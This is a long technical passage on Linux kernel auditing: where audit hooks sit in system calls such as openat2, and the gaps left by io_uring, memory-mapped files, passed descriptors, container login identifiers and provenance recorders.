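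In January 2015 Moore posted a more thorough repair in five patches. Moore admitted that the matching code had probably had subtle bugs for some time and that the recent changes had "definitely broken" it, so the log could contain duplicate file names. The new code compares inode numbers and devices where an entry has them, and compares names only if the inode number is not yet known. This reliance on the inode number follows the same reasoning as Schaufler's reply.

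Two of the other patches dealt with the freed names. Several kernel functions created temporary name objects that disappeared when the function returned, while the audit code still had pointers to them. Moore replaced these with objects that have a reference count, which is the number of current users. The audit system adds one to the count when it stores a name and subtracts one when it has written its records, and the kernel frees the memory only when the count reaches zero.

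Reference counting is a standard technique, and Moore had considered it for the previous repair but thought it too large a change so late in a release. Reference counting replaced special arrangements between the file and audit code that Moore thought it would be "kind" to call ugly. An earlier version of the series crashed some machines at startup, and Viro supplied the fix. When the work was ready for the main kernel, Viro wrote in the Linux kernel's *Merge branch 'getname2'* that it got rid of "quite a pile of kludges".

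### Names and numbers that still went astray

The new count was reliable only if one thread at a time used a name. This stopped being true with io_uring, a Linux facility that lets programs queue requests for the kernel to carry out later, often on a different thread. Two threads could then change the same count at once, which could crash the kernel. A fix to the Linux kernel (2023) made each change to the count atomic, so that simultaneous changes could not interfere with each other.

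The records had a separate problem, because the name and the inode could end up in different places. When a program queued a request, the kernel copied the path name and added it to the audit list of the thread that did the queuing. Viro explained in *allow incomplete imports of filenames* that the audit code later looked for the name in the list of the thread carrying out the request. Viro's solution copies the name at once but hands it to the audit system only when that thread starts work. It is part of the series that went into Linux 7.0, and Viro could then drop the atomic count as unnecessary.

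Inode numbers were also unreliable on 32-bit machines, where the kernel stored them in 32 bits although some file systems use 64. Layton noted that several file systems squeezed their longer identifiers into the smaller field, so the kernel had no universal identifier for an inode. The audit code also cut off any number that was too long, which, according to Layton, led to incorrect log entries and to rules that failed to match properly. Two files whose numbers differed only in the bits that were cut off would have looked like one file in the log. Layton widened the audit fields to 64 bits in March 2026, and a patch for the Linux distribution openEuler cites the change as part of the main kernel. Most servers have 64-bit processors and never had this fault, but it may affect logs from older embedded devices.

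## Where in the system call the record is made

Linux can put the right inode number in a PATH record because it collects the number during the kernel's own lookup. A recorder that ran earlier in the same call would have only the name. The audit hook is the point in the code where a system collects the information for an audit record. Its position determines what the record can contain and which failed attempts the system records.

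| Position of the hook | What the recorder can know | What can still change | Which failed attempts it can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call entry | The call number and the raw arguments | Text in user memory; the object that a name or descriptor leads to | All of them, but not that they will fail |
| Just before the kernel uses the object | The kernel's own copy of the arguments, and the object it reached | The result, because a later step may fail | Only those that pass every earlier check |
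| Call exit | The result, and whatever the kernel kept from earlier steps | Nothing in the call itself, though names and user memory may no longer match it | All that return, with details only from the steps they reached |

Linux's audit system collects data at all three positions and writes the event at the end. In event 4101, the register values come from the entry, the name and inode from the middle, and the success and exit fields from the end.

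Most audit rules apply when a call exits, so the kernel has to gather names and directories for calls that it may not log. Torvalds (2026) complained to Moore in April about one such step, in which the audit code records the working directory when it stores a path name. When many processes share a working directory, they all update the same reference count, and the processors compete for the memory that holds it.

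Raw arguments have also become less informative. The older open call passes its flags in a register, but openat2 passes the address of a structure, open_how, that contains the flags, the permissions for a new file and the restrictions on the lookup. Richard Guy Briggs, a Red Hat kernel engineer, noted in a patch that this makes the four arguments in a SYSCALL record of little use for openat2. The patch, which Moore (2021) reviewed, added an OPENAT2 record with the structure's contents. A patch under discussion in July 2026, *add FSOPEN record to log filesystem name*, would add a similar record for fsopen, which takes the name of a file system type as text.

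### Hooks next to the object

The best-known hooks of the middle kind belong to Linux Security Modules (LSM), a framework that lets an administrator add an access control policy to the kernel. LSM began after the US National Security Agency presented its own policy system, SELinux, to the kernel developers. Linus Torvalds preferred a general mechanism that could support competing systems. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes the result.

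The Linux Security Modules (LSM) hooks run just before the kernel uses one of its own objects. When a process opens a file, the kernel looks up the inode, checks for errors, applies the ordinary permission rules and only then calls the module, which can allow or refuse the access. LSM's designers also considered checking calls at system call entry, which a module can do without any change to the kernel. They rejected this because it allows races, may duplicate kernel code and may not give the module enough context for a decision.

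By the time the kernel calls a security module, it has turned the paths and descriptor numbers passed to the system call into internal structures. The module receives those structures, so it doesn't need to read user memory or look up the path again, and the file it checks is the one the kernel is about to open. An audit record made at the same point would have the same advantage.

Wright and colleagues limited the framework to access control and left out auditing, which some security projects had asked for. They did so partly because kernel developers agreed more widely on the need for access control. A module can still log its own decisions.

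Such a log has a large gap, because most of the hooks are restrictive. The module can refuse access that the kernel is about to grant, but the kernel doesn't call the module if it has already refused access itself. In Red Hat's example, the kernel's ordinary permission check stops a user from reading the SSH server's configuration file. A log written from the hook that guards the file would omit this attempt, which an investigator would probably find more interesting than most successful opens.

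Wright and colleagues explained that the kernel abandons many system calls as soon as it detects an error, so calling the module every time would have required many more hooks. They made a limited exception for capabilities, the separate privileges that together make up the root user's power in Linux. When an ordinary check fails, the kernel may call the module to check whether the process has a privilege that overrides the failure. A module could log this second check, but it covers only the process's privileges and doesn't identify the file.

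A call can also fail after it reaches the hook. The 2002 code for creating a directory has one hook before the operation and another after it, and the kernel calls the second only if the operation succeeds. If the operation fails because the disk is full, a log written at the first hook will still contain the permitted attempt, even though no directory was created.

Some hooks don't receive a finished object. The hook for mounting a file system gets the device's name as text. In November 2025, Song Liu proposed letting BPF programs, small programs that the kernel verifies and runs, resolve that name when they act as a security module. Viro (2025) replied that Liu's example showed why the idea was "fundamentally worthless". The module's lookup would be separate from the kernel's, so the two could lead to different devices. By May 2026, Liu was on the fourth version of a patch series that replaces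 this hook with several more specific ones, according to the security mailing list's *May 2026 Archives by thread*.

### Seven steps of openat2

Linux's own audit hook for path names is inside the function that copies the name from user memory. A kernel patch on the automated testing service syzbot shows that the function copies the text, returns early if there was an error, and otherwise passes the copy to the audit code. A record of a failed call therefore contains the path name only if the copy succeeded.

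Viro describes a consequence of this in a 2025 message, *audit reporting (or not reporting) pathnames on early failures in syscalls*. He divides openat2 into seven steps, and the call ends at the first step that fails.

| Step | What the kernel does | Is the path name recorded if this step fails? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the stated size of the open_how structure | No |
| 2 | Copies the structure from user memory | No |
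| 3 | Checks the flags, permissions and lookup restrictions in it | No |
| 4 | Copies the path name, and rejects it if it is empty or too long | No |
| 5 | Reserves an unused file descriptor | Yes |
| 6 | Allocates an empty structure for the open file | Yes |
| 7 | Finds the file and opens it | Yes |

Suppose Ana's program asks for notes.txt twice. The first time, it passes a combination of flags that makes no sense, and the call fails at step 3. The second time, the flags are fine, but the program already has as many files open as it is allowed, and the call fails at step 5. If a rule covers every openat2 call, the log might contain these lines, which are constructed and shortened:

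```
type=SYSCALL syscall=437 success=no exit=-22 items=0

type=SYSCALL syscall=437 success=no exit=-24 items=1
type=PATH item=0 name="notes.txt" nametype=UNKNOWN
```

The number 437 is openat2, -22 means "invalid argument" and -24 means "too many open files". Neither attempt reached the file, so neither event has an inode number. Only the second event shows which file the program tried to open. The first also lacks a CWD record, because the audit code never stored a path name for that call.

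Viro could see no reason for the difference. The name is understandably missing at step 4, because the kernel failed to get it. But the path name is irrelevant to both a shortage of descriptors and an invalid flag. The kernel records it in one case and not the other only because a programmer put the copying step between the two checks.

One of the patches would have moved the copying step after step 5, so the log would no longer have included the path name when a call failed for lack of a descriptor. The change would hardly have affected programs. A call with both an overlong name and no descriptor available would have returned the descriptor error instead of the name error, which Viro considered perfectly fine.

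Viro set out three possible policies:

1. The kernel keeps the existing order for good. If it now copies the path name before some check, it must always do so. Developers would have to document this rule and watch for violations, and Viro was "pretty sure" that similar changes had already gone into the kernel unnoticed.
2. Developers may reorder the steps freely, provided that the kernel copies the name before using it. This is the easiest policy for everyone except the people who depend on audit.
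3. The kernel copies the path name as early as possible in every call. This would give audit users the most, and a reviewer could judge a change from the new code alone, without comparing it with the old. But it would require many changes across the kernel.

Viro preferred to allow free reordering but said the choice depended on what audit users needed. No document specified when the kernel copies the name, so audit users could rely only on current behavior. Briggs added the audit users' mailing list to the discussion to get Steve Grubb's opinion on security certification.

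Viro's final patch for *do_sys_openat2()* (2026) kept the existing behavior for openat2. The code still copies the path name after the flag checks and before the kernel reserves a descriptor, so Ana's two failures would leave the same records as before. Torvalds merged the patch for Linux 7.0 as one of 68, and the merge appears in the kernel's history of the file that contains openat2.

This result is compatible with all three policies, and Viro doesn't choose between them in the cover letter of his *struct filename series*. An investigator therefore can't assume that a later kernel, or another system call, will record path names for the same failures. A programmer can also easily overlook the dependence. Torvalds (2025) liked an earlier version of the series but asked whether Viro could make it very explicit which parts of the code existed purely for audit.

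The patch did make one small change, to when the kernel reports that a name is too long. The kernel now keeps that error until it tries to open the file, after reserving a descriptor. If the name is too long and no descriptor is available, the call therefore fails with "too many open files" instead of "name too long". Its record has no path name in either version, but the exit value is different.

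Placing the hook in the copying function can also add misleading entries to the log. Viro's series corrected two system calls that had used this function for text that was not a path name. One of them, sysfs, can take the name of a file system type, such as "ext4". Because the audit code treated everything the function copied as a path name, a log from before the fix could contain a PATH record for a file called "ext4" that no program had asked for.

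### Failures that a file rule misses

Path names in a failed event matter only if the audit system keeps the event. Ana's original rule matches a single inode, and neither of her failed openat2 calls reached an inode, so the rule would not have logged either call. An administrator who wants to see early failures needs a rule that selects the system call itself, which will produce many more events.

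The same limit affects attempts blocked by a directory's permissions. Olson (2019), in *Not seeing access denied audit messages in restricted subdirectories*, set up two audit rules and found that denied attempts below a closed directory left no events. If a user may not search a directory, the kernel stops before reaching the files inside it. Olson asked how to request a kernel change that would produce an event even without a valid path.

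Creating a file is also difficult to audit, because a file that doesn't exist yet has no inode. For calls such as mkdir, the kernel makes a provisional audit entry for the new object before checking permissions and overwrites it if the operation succeeds, so a refused attempt still leaves an entry. But Jori Koolstra found in 2026 that the kernel made no such entry when a program tried to create a file through open and failed. The log might then have less information about a refused creation through open than about one through mknod, another call that creates files.

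Koolstra's patch makes the audit entry before the kernel returns the error. Moore (2026) approved the audit changes on 24 July. Three days later, Koolstra (2026) was still asking whether the patch would go through the file system or the audit developers, so it was not yet in the main kernel.

In an earlier attempt, which Moore discussed in June, Koolstra wanted to copy the order of steps in mknod. In mknod, the kernel makes the audit entry before the ordinary permission checks but after a security module check that uses the path, so it makes no entry if the module refuses at that check. The 2002 design put the module's check last, but that order no longer holds for every call.

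### Monitors that keep their own copy of kernel state

For many calls, a monitor at the entry has only a descriptor number and may need to know what the descriptor refers to. It can work this out from earlier calls. Janus initially used this method, and Garfinkel described how its record of descriptors came to differ from the kernel's.

The policy in Garfinkel's example let a web server accept TCP connections on port 80. The server could also create UDP sockets, for example to look up host names, but could not bind them to a local port. The call that binds a socket doesn't include the protocol, so Janus recorded each socket's protocol when the program created it.

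| Call | What descriptor 7 is in Janus's notes | What it is in the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Create a UDP socket, descriptor 6 | – | – |
| Create a TCP socket, descriptor 7 | TCP | TCP |
| Close descriptor 7 | TCP | Closed |
| Duplicate descriptor 6 as 7, using dup2 | TCP | UDP |
| Bind descriptor 7 to port 80 | TCP | UDP |

Janus allowed the last call because it kept its own copy of the kernel's descriptor table and didn't update that copy when dup2 changed the original. No second thread was involved, and Janus read every argument correctly.

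The developers could have added dup2 and the other duplicating calls to Janus's bookkeeping. Instead, they chose to query the kernel for the socket's type, through an existing interface they had initially overlooked. Garfinkel concluded that a monitor should avoid copying kernel state and base its decisions on as little state as possible. The mistake was found only during a rewrite several years later, although the programmers who made it had considerable Unix experience and several other people had looked over the code.

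An investigator can make the same mistake with a finished audit log. Generally, only calls that take a path name produce a PATH record, so the record of a write contains just a descriptor number, such as 3. To identify the file, the investigator has to find the open call that returned 3 and check that nothing closed, replaced or duplicated the descriptor in between. If the audit rules left out dup2, the investigator can't rule this out from the log. A hook next to the object could record the inode with each write, but this would lengthen the record of a very common call.

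### Comparing two positions in one tool

Tracee, Aqua Security's tool for reporting activity on Linux systems, can collect events at more than one point in a system call. The company's *Secure Tracing and Race Conditions* warns that Tracee's system call events are open to argument races and recommends also collecting the matching LSM event for critical monitoring. For example, when one program starts another, the execve event contains the requested program's name, while the security_bprm_check event comes from the hook where the kernel checks the program file before running it.

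The documentation treats a difference between the requested path and the file's actual path as a sign of an attempted attack. That seems too strong, because a request can go through a symbolic link. On many Linux systems, /bin is a link to /usr/bin, so the request may contain /bin/ls when the file is /usr/bin/ls. Starting a script can also cause a difference, because the kernel checks both the script and the interpreter that runs it. An analyst needs to rule out these ordinary causes before treating a difference as a sign of an attack.

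Both events are still worth keeping, because each covers failures that the other can't. A request for a program that doesn't exist produces an execve event but never reaches the later LSM check. If both events appear, the LSM event is better evidence of which file the kernel was about to run, while the execve event records what the calling program asked for. Neither proves that the new program started. Confirming that requires the result of the call.

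### Catching every call without changing the kernel

A monitor outside the kernel also has to catch every call. *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) calls this exhaustive interposition and finds that the leading fast methods don't achieve it. The slower methods use Linux's own interfaces. The tracing interface ptrace catches every call, but switching between the program and the monitor is too slow for busy servers. Syscall User Dispatch, a newer interface that sends the program a signal at each call, is faster but still slow.

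Binary rewriting avoids most of this overhead by changing the program's machine code. On x86-64 processors, the instruction that makes a system call is only two bytes long, too short to replace with an ordinary jump to the monitor. The tool zpoline replaces it with another two-byte instruction, which jumps to the address in a certain register. That register already holds the system call number, usually below 500, so the program jumps to one of the lowest addresses in its memory. Zpoline fills these addresses with instructions that do nothing, and the program runs through them to reach the monitor.

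zpoline rewrites only the code that is present when the program starts, so it misses calls from code that the program loads or generates later. It also has to distinguish real system call instructions from the same two bytes inside a longer instruction. Its successor, lazypoline, waits until an instruction makes its first system call, catches that call with Syscall User Dispatch, and then rewrites the instruction. Gómez Moreno and colleagues found that both tools could still miss calls and could corrupt the program's code and data. For an audit system, a missed call is a missing entry, and corruption means that the recorder has changed the behavior it was supposed to observe.

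Their own tool, K23, combines rewriting with ptrace and Syscall User Dispatch, and does part of its work before the program runs. In their evaluation, it avoided the faults of the earlier tools and was still highly efficient. But a tool that catches every call can still be subject to argument races.

K23 also runs in the memory of the program it monitors, and its design assumes that a separate mechanism protects the monitor's internal data. Gómez Moreno and colleagues preferred this to modifying the operating system, which they considered hard to maintain and a burden on the Trusted Computing Base. That objection is weaker for auditing, because the National Computer Security Center's rules already required the recorder to be part of that base.

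## Effects that pass through no audited call

A recorder can catch every system call, copy each argument correctly and still miss a change to a file. Some changes need no system call of their own, and others happen in a different process from the one that caused them.

### Permission and use

When a process opens a file for writing, the kernel checks its permission once and returns a descriptor. The record of that call shows that the process could write to the file, but not whether it did, when, or what it wrote.

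Suppose Ana's program opens notes.txt for reading and writing on Friday and keeps it open. The program might write nothing, or it might replace the whole text on Monday, but the audit event for opening the file would be the same either way. If an administrator removed Ana's write permission on Saturday, Monday's write would normally still succeed, because the kernel checked the permission on Friday.

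The flags sometimes show more. If Ana types `date > notes.txt`, her shell opens the file with the hexadecimal flags value 241, which means "write only, create the file if necessary, and empty it first". The kernel empties the file during the call, so a successful event with these flags shows that any earlier text is gone, but not what replaced it.

Linux's file rules deliberately leave out reads and writes. According to *auditctl(8)*, the manual page for the program that loads audit rules, these calls would overwhelm the logs, so a rule on a file checks the flags of the open call instead. Grubb (2021), in *audit, io_uring, io-wq*, explained that security requirements generally concern access to resources, such as opening a file or accepting a connection. Grubb's example was a medical discovery whose owners must know everyone who looked at the documents in case of a leak. Recording opens suits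 that purpose, since anyone who opened a document could have read it, but it is much less useful for finding out who changed a figure in one.

An administrator can still add a rule for the write call. Each record then contains the file descriptor, the number of bytes the program asked to write and the number the kernel accepted, but not the data.

### Files mapped into memory

A process can also change a file without calling write. The mmap system call attaches a file to a range of the process's memory. If the mapping is shared, that memory is the kernel's cached copy of the file, and anything the process stores there becomes part of the file.

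| Step | System call | What the trail can show |
|---|---|---|
| The program opens the file for reading and writing | open | The file, the process and the flags |
| It maps the file into memory | mmap | The descriptor and the type of access |
| It closes the descriptor | close | The descriptor |
| It changes balance 17 from 100 to 900 | None | Nothing |
| It changes balance 17 back to 100 | None | Nothing |

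A mapping outlasts the descriptor, so the close doesn't mean that the program had finished with the file. Comparing copies of the file from before and after the run wouldn't show whether it had, because balance 17 ended at its starting value.

The kernel detects some of this activity. Memory is divided into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and the first change to a page since the kernel last saved it normally causes a page fault, an interruption in which the kernel marks the page as changed. But a page fault isn't a system call, and further changes to the same page cause no fault until the kernel has saved it again. Recording page faults would show that a page had changed, but not how often or in what way.

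Recorders that use security hooks can cover more of the mapping itself. *Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection* (2025) reports that CamFlow, a recorder built on Linux Security Modules, captures events beyond those the audit system offers, including memory operations. However, *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of Linux 4.3 that found no hook for unmapping memory or for detaching shared memory. Kernel developers have since added some of the missing hooks. Without a hook for unmapping, a recorder can record when a program gained the ability to change a file through memory but not when it lost it.

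### Routes through another process

Garfinkel distinguished direct paths to a resource, such as calling open on a file, from indirect paths that most monitoring tools missed. Each indirect path leaves some trace in an audit trail, but the trail is missing a link.

| Indirect path | What the trail can show | Missing link |
|---|---|---|
| One process opens a file and passes the descriptor to another | The first process opening the file; a message between the two | That the message gave the second process access to this file |
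| Two processes share memory | Each process attaching the memory | Whether data passed, in which direction and when |
| A process crashes, and the kernel saves its memory in a file (a core dump) | The process and the signal that ended it | Which file now contains the data |
| A process asks a service to do something | The service opening a file under its own identity | Which request caused it |

Passing a descriptor can also change its number, because the kernel chooses a free number in the receiving process. For example, descriptor 3 in the sender may become 7 in the receiver. If the audit rules cover writes, the log will then show the receiver writing to descriptor 7, although no open call in that process returned 7.

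A simpler form of this happens whenever someone redirects output. If Ana types `sort notes.txt > sorted.txt`, the shell's new child process opens sorted.txt before it starts `sort`. The record of the open therefore has the shell's program name, and `sort` writes to a file it never opened. The reader can still link the open to `sort` because the process number stays the same when `sort` replaces the shell, whereas two unrelated processes have no such number in common.

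Garfinkel described how two restricted programs, one with access to sensitive data and the other with access to the network, could cooperate to leak the data while each followed its own rules. They could do this by passing a descriptor, but also through shared memory. Garfinkel acknowledged that the general problem of confining information goes well beyond system calls.

Garfinkel pointed out that a program with no permission to open files can still create one by dumping core. The dump can contain the text of any document the program had in memory. Linux's audit system records the crash, but that record omits the dump file's name. Many Linux distributions pass the dump to a separate program that saves it, so the new file appears in the log under that program's process.

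Garfinkel's example of a helper service is nscd, which looks up user accounts for other programs and caches the results. The first request may cause nscd to read /etc/passwd, the list of accounts, but it can answer later requests for the same account from memory. A log could therefore contain a single read of /etc/passwd by nscd, although dozens of programs had obtained information from that file.

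### The service that acted and the program that asked

A helper can also do something its caller had no right to do. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX and collected statistics in a file there, so the administrators gave it a license to write to any file in SYSX. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system checked the compiler's license and let it overwrite the billing information.

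The compiler had two sources of authority, its own license and the rights of the user who ran it, and could not specify which one to use. Hardy thought the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler received its license.

An audit record of this event would have correctly shown that the compiler opened the billing file for writing, but not that the file name came from the user or that the operating system allowed the access only because of the license. The record could have included the user's account, since the user ran the compiler directly. If the compiler had been an already running service, the record would have contained the service's account instead.

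Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. This would have helped an auditor, because the choice could have been recorded. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the change covered only file access. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and give permission to use it. They are different from the Linux privileges of the same name. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would hold another for its statistics.

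UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* show how to do something similar on Unix. A launcher with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If a user named the billing file instead, the open would fail, and the log would attribute the attempt to the launcher. This improves the log in one respect, because the open now belongs to the party that chose the file. However, the compiler writes to the file, so an auditor has to trace the passed descriptor to find out which program changed it.

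### What the login identifier preserves

Linux keeps one record of the original user, the login identifier (auid in event 4101). Child processes inherit it, and switching accounts doesn't change it. If Ana uses sudo to edit a system file as root, the record has uid=0 but auid=1000.

This works as long as an unbroken line of child processes leads from Ana's login to the event. ADMIN Magazine's *Managing containers with Podman* reports that a process in a container started with Podman kept the user's login identifier, 1000, because the container descended from the user's own command. With Docker, the command asks a service to start the container. That service started at boot and never had a login identifier, so the process in the container had 4294967295. According to *audit.rules(7)*, the audit system uses −1 for a login identifier that nobody has set, and −1 printed as an unsigned number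 is 4294967295.

The article *Podman* on opensource.com shows an audit event from when a container started by Docker changed /etc/shadow, where Linux keeps its password hashes. The record listed the program as `touch` and the user as root, but the login identifier was unset. Anyone with permission to use Docker could have produced the same record.

Inheritance can also lead to a wrong name in the record instead of a missing one. If an administrator starts a service directly from a login session, the service inherits the administrator's identifier, and everything it later does for other people is recorded under that identifier.

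Some services can avoid these problems. The job scheduler cron runs each job in a separate process, so it can set that process's login identifier to the job's owner. A database that handles hundreds of users in one process can't do this, because a single kernel operation may serve several of them. Ubuntu's manual page for auditctl describes a setting that makes the login identifier tamper-proof but causes problems in some kinds of container. The setting prevents a privileged process from changing the identifier, but doesn't assign one if none was set.

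### Operations queued through io_uring

With io_uring, the Linux facility for queuing requests, even opening a file may not need its own system call. Chowdhury (2026), in *uringscope*, describes two queues in memory that the program shares with the kernel. The program puts requests in one, and the kernel puts results in the other. A single call, io_uring_enter, can submit a batch of requests. In SQPOLL mode, a kernel thread keeps checking the queue for new requests, so the program can submit them without making a call.

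A monitor at system call entry therefore records the creation of the queues and perhaps some calls to io_uring_enter, but not the requests. Chowdhury notes that someone raised this problem in 2020 on the mailing list of strace, a common tracing tool that still doesn't show the requests. A request may also identify a file by its position in a table that belongs to the queue, so even a reader who had the request would need that table, as well as the process's descriptors, to identify the file.

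Linux's own audit system lost coverage too, although it collects path names deep inside the kernel. Opening a file through io_uring runs much the same kernel code as opening it the usual way, and reaches the same audit hooks. But those hooks did nothing unless the process was in the middle of a system call, as the old code in Moore's *[PATCH v4 0/8] Add LSM access controls and auditing to io_uring* (2021) shows. The audit system began an event only when a system call began, so it had no event to attach the path name to.

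Moore had posted the first version of the repair, *Add LSM access controls and auditing to io_uring* (2021), on 21 May. Richard Guy Briggs argued in the discussion that a memory-mapped queue had bypassed the system call. The creator of io_uring, Axboe (2021), in *[RFC PATCH 2/9] audit,io_uring,io-wq*, disagreed. He called the queue just a delivery mechanism and said that in SQPOLL mode a thread related to the original one did the actual work. This is a good answer to the worry that io_uring escapes permission checks, since io_uring shares much of the code that makes them, but it doesn't help an audit system that depends on the start of a call.

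Moore's commit *audit,io_uring,io-wq* adds an audit event for each relevant io_uring operation, including those that kernel threads carry out later. io_uring first appeared in Linux 5.1, but the commit was not included until 5.16, so logs from versions 5.1 through 5.15 may lack these operations.

The new record, URINGOP, contains less than a SYSCALL record. Moore's sample shows that process 15681, running as root, successfully carried out operation 19, which closes a file. The record has no arguments, program name or login identifier. Moore removed the login identifier in the fourth version of the patches. If a kernel thread carries out the operation, the event may contain no SYSCALL record to supply the missing fields, and the reader has to look for earlier events with the same process number.

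Developers can exempt an operation from auditing, and Moore warned them to take great care when doing so. Grubb thought perhaps a quarter to a third of the operations looked interesting. *[RFC PATCH 2/9] audit,io_uring,io-wq* lists twelve candidates, including opening, renaming and deleting files and making network connections, but not plain reads and writes. The distinction between permission and use is therefore much the same as for ordinary calls.

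Many systems don't allow io_uring. Docker's default security profile blocks it, and Google disabled it on its servers because of the risk of attacks. Where it is allowed, tools can observe requests at specific points inside the kernel, but these points change between versions. Chowdhury's tool, uringscope, handles Linux 5.15 to 6.17. In tests with fast disks, a mode that keeps only totals reduced throughput by 0.7% to 9.9%, but totals would be of little use as an audit trail. A second mode records each request and counts any records it drops.

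### What provenance recorders capture

Researchers have built many tools that turn system events into a provenance graph, which links processes, files and connections by the data that flows between them. In *ProvMark*, Chan, Pasquier and colleagues (2019) tested which system calls these tools capture. For each call, they compiled two nearly identical programs, one with the call and one without it. To test close, for example, both programs opened a file but only one closed it. They ran each program several times under the tool being tested, discarded details that varied between runs, such as time stamps, and subtracted one graph from the other. The difference showed how the tool recorded the call, and an empty difference meant that the call had left no trace in the graph.

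One study tested 44 system calls from 22 families with three recorders. SPADE used the Linux audit system, OPUS intercepted calls to the C library, and CamFlow used security hooks inside the kernel. All three ran close to their default settings.

| Activity (calls tested) | SPADE | OPUS | CamFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file (open) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read or write (read, write) | Yes | No | Yes |
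| Duplicate a descriptor (dup) | No | Yes | No |
| Change a file's owner (chown) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Create a symbolic link (symlink) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Create a pipe between processes (pipe) | No | Yes | No |
| Copy data from one pipe to another (tee) | No | No | Yes |
| Create a special file in a given directory (mknodat) | No | No | No |

Of the 44 calls, 12 left no trace in SPADE, 11 in OPUS and 9 in CamFlow, excluding results that Chan and colleagues attributed to ProvMark's limitations. Some of these omissions were deliberate. For example, SPADE doesn't record a duplicated descriptor directly, though it may capture later activity that uses it.

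A call can also be recorded too late to link the processes involved. When a process creates a child with vfork, the parent has to wait until the child exits or starts a different program. Linux's audit system reports a call when it ends, so SPADE received records of the child's activity before the record of the vfork call, and its graph didn't connect the child to its parent.

Investigators can draw only limited conclusions from the study. No independent standard existed for the graphs, so the recorders' developers, some of them coauthors, decided whether each one was correct. The tests also covered single, successful calls with predictable results. In a separate example, only OPUS recorded an ordinary user's failed attempt to replace /etc/passwd by renaming another file.

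Seven years later, Houssel and colleagues tested how many events recorders lose under load. They triggered a known number of events, such as 50,000 process creations, and counted how many appeared in the output. The four tools that built graphs, CamFlow, ProvBPF, ConProv and SPADE, lost between 90% and 100% of events in most of the tests. CamFlow recorded every process creation but lost about 95% of events in the file and network tests, where it also increased processor time by 45% and 55%. This measure would overstate the losses of a tool that merged repeated events, but merging seems unlikely to explain losses this large in all four.

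The exception was the tool in Sekar, Kimm and Aich's *eAudit*, which lost nothing. It monitored 81 system calls and increased processor time by 5.9% in the network test and 12% in the file test. It achieved this partly by writing out a plain stream of calls, from which an investigator can build a graph later. But eAudit attaches to system calls, so it does not record changes to mapped memory.

Houssel and colleagues found that no tool that selected a set of system calls had checked whether that set was sufficient for a complete graph, so coverage remains an open question.

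### Recording enough to replay

A technique called record and replay can, in principle, capture all of a program's reads, writes and changes to memory. A recorder saves everything that enters the program from outside, including the results of system calls, the data it reads and the timing of signals, along with the order in which its threads use shared memory. An investigator can then rerun the program with the same inputs in the same order. The program repeats the same computation, so the investigator can observe every change to memory, including both changes to balance 17.

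This answers part of Grubb's objection to recording reads and writes, because the detail doesn't have to go into a log that someone must search. The investigator can examine just one program over one period. Also, nobody has to decide in advance which memory matters.

However, the recorder has to save the data itself, while an audit system would save only a file's name. If Ana's program reads a confidential database, the recording must include a copy of what the program read, unless the database is guaranteed to remain available and unchanged. Programs with several threads are harder to record because the result can depend on which thread reaches a piece of memory first. A recorder can run the threads one at a time, which slows down programs that rely on several processors, or log the order of their memory accesses, which takes time and storage.

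Shared memory also remains a problem when the recorder covers only one of the processes that use it. If another process writes to the memory, the new value reaches the recorded program without a system call. The recorder has to cover that process as well, or save each value the recorded program reads from the shared memory.

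## From system events to activities and intentions

Even a complete and accurate record, in which each path name leads to the right inode, gives the reader only a list of opens, writes and renames. An investigator usually wants to know about an activity, such as whether Ana edited a document, or about a purpose, such as whether she copied it for safekeeping or to sell it. With extra information about the program, the investigator can often identify the activity, but the purpose is harder to establish.

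### Saving a document

Ana opens notes.txt in a text editor, corrects a line and saves the file. Many editors save by writing the new text to a temporary file and renaming it over the original, so that a crash can't leave a half-written document. A complete record of this constructed example might contain these calls.

| What Ana does | System call | Inode involved |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the document | Open notes.txt, read-only | 52177 |
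| | Read the text, then close the file | 52177 |
| Saves it | Create .notes.tmp and open it for writing | 52240 |
| | Write the new text | 52240 |
| | Force the data to disk, then close the file | 52240 |
| | Rename .notes.tmp to notes.txt | 52240 takes the name from 52177 |

An investigator who wants to know when someone last changed notes.txt will find nothing by searching for writes to it or for calls that opened it for writing. The editor opened notes.txt only to read it, and wrote the new text to a file with a different name and inode number.

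Searching by inode number, usually the best way to identify a file, doesn't solve this. A search for 52177 finds the old version and the moment it lost its name, but not the new text, which is in a separate file even though Ana thinks of notes.txt as one document with a history.

The rename is evidence that one file replaced the other as the document. But the same rename would appear if Ana saved without editing anything, if the editor saved automatically, or if a script restored yesterday's copy. The reader has to know how this editor behaves to choose among these explanations.

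Even one editor may not always save files in the same way. Kuperman and Spafford, in *Generation of Application Level Audit Data via Library Interposition* (1998), printed a trace of Vim 5.1 saving a three-line file. Vim copied the file to a backup, emptied the original, wrote the text back into it and deleted the backup. A search for writes to the original file would have found that save. Lee, Zhang and Xu, in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (2013), describe Vim as editing a separate swap file and renaming it over the original, and the same search would miss a save made that way.

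The 1998 trace also has about twenty calls for this one save. Vim read 46 bytes from the original and later wrote 46 bytes back, so a reader can't tell from the byte counts whether the user had changed anything.

### An early request for application records

A text editor could write "user saved notes.txt" in its own log, so that nobody would have to infer the save from system events. Such application-level audit data describes events in the program's terms instead of the kernel's. Kuperman and Spafford, at Purdue University, cited a 1997 survey of misuse detection systems that found such data "often insufficient". Developers normally have to add the logging code themselves, and many don't.

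Kuperman and Spafford looked for a way to collect more data without the developer's help. Programs rely on shared libraries for common tasks, such as copying text or allocating memory. On Linux and Solaris, an environment variable can make a program load another library before the usual ones. When the program calls a function, the added library records the call and its arguments, then passes the call to the original function. This technique, called library interposition, works without the program's source code or a new version of it.

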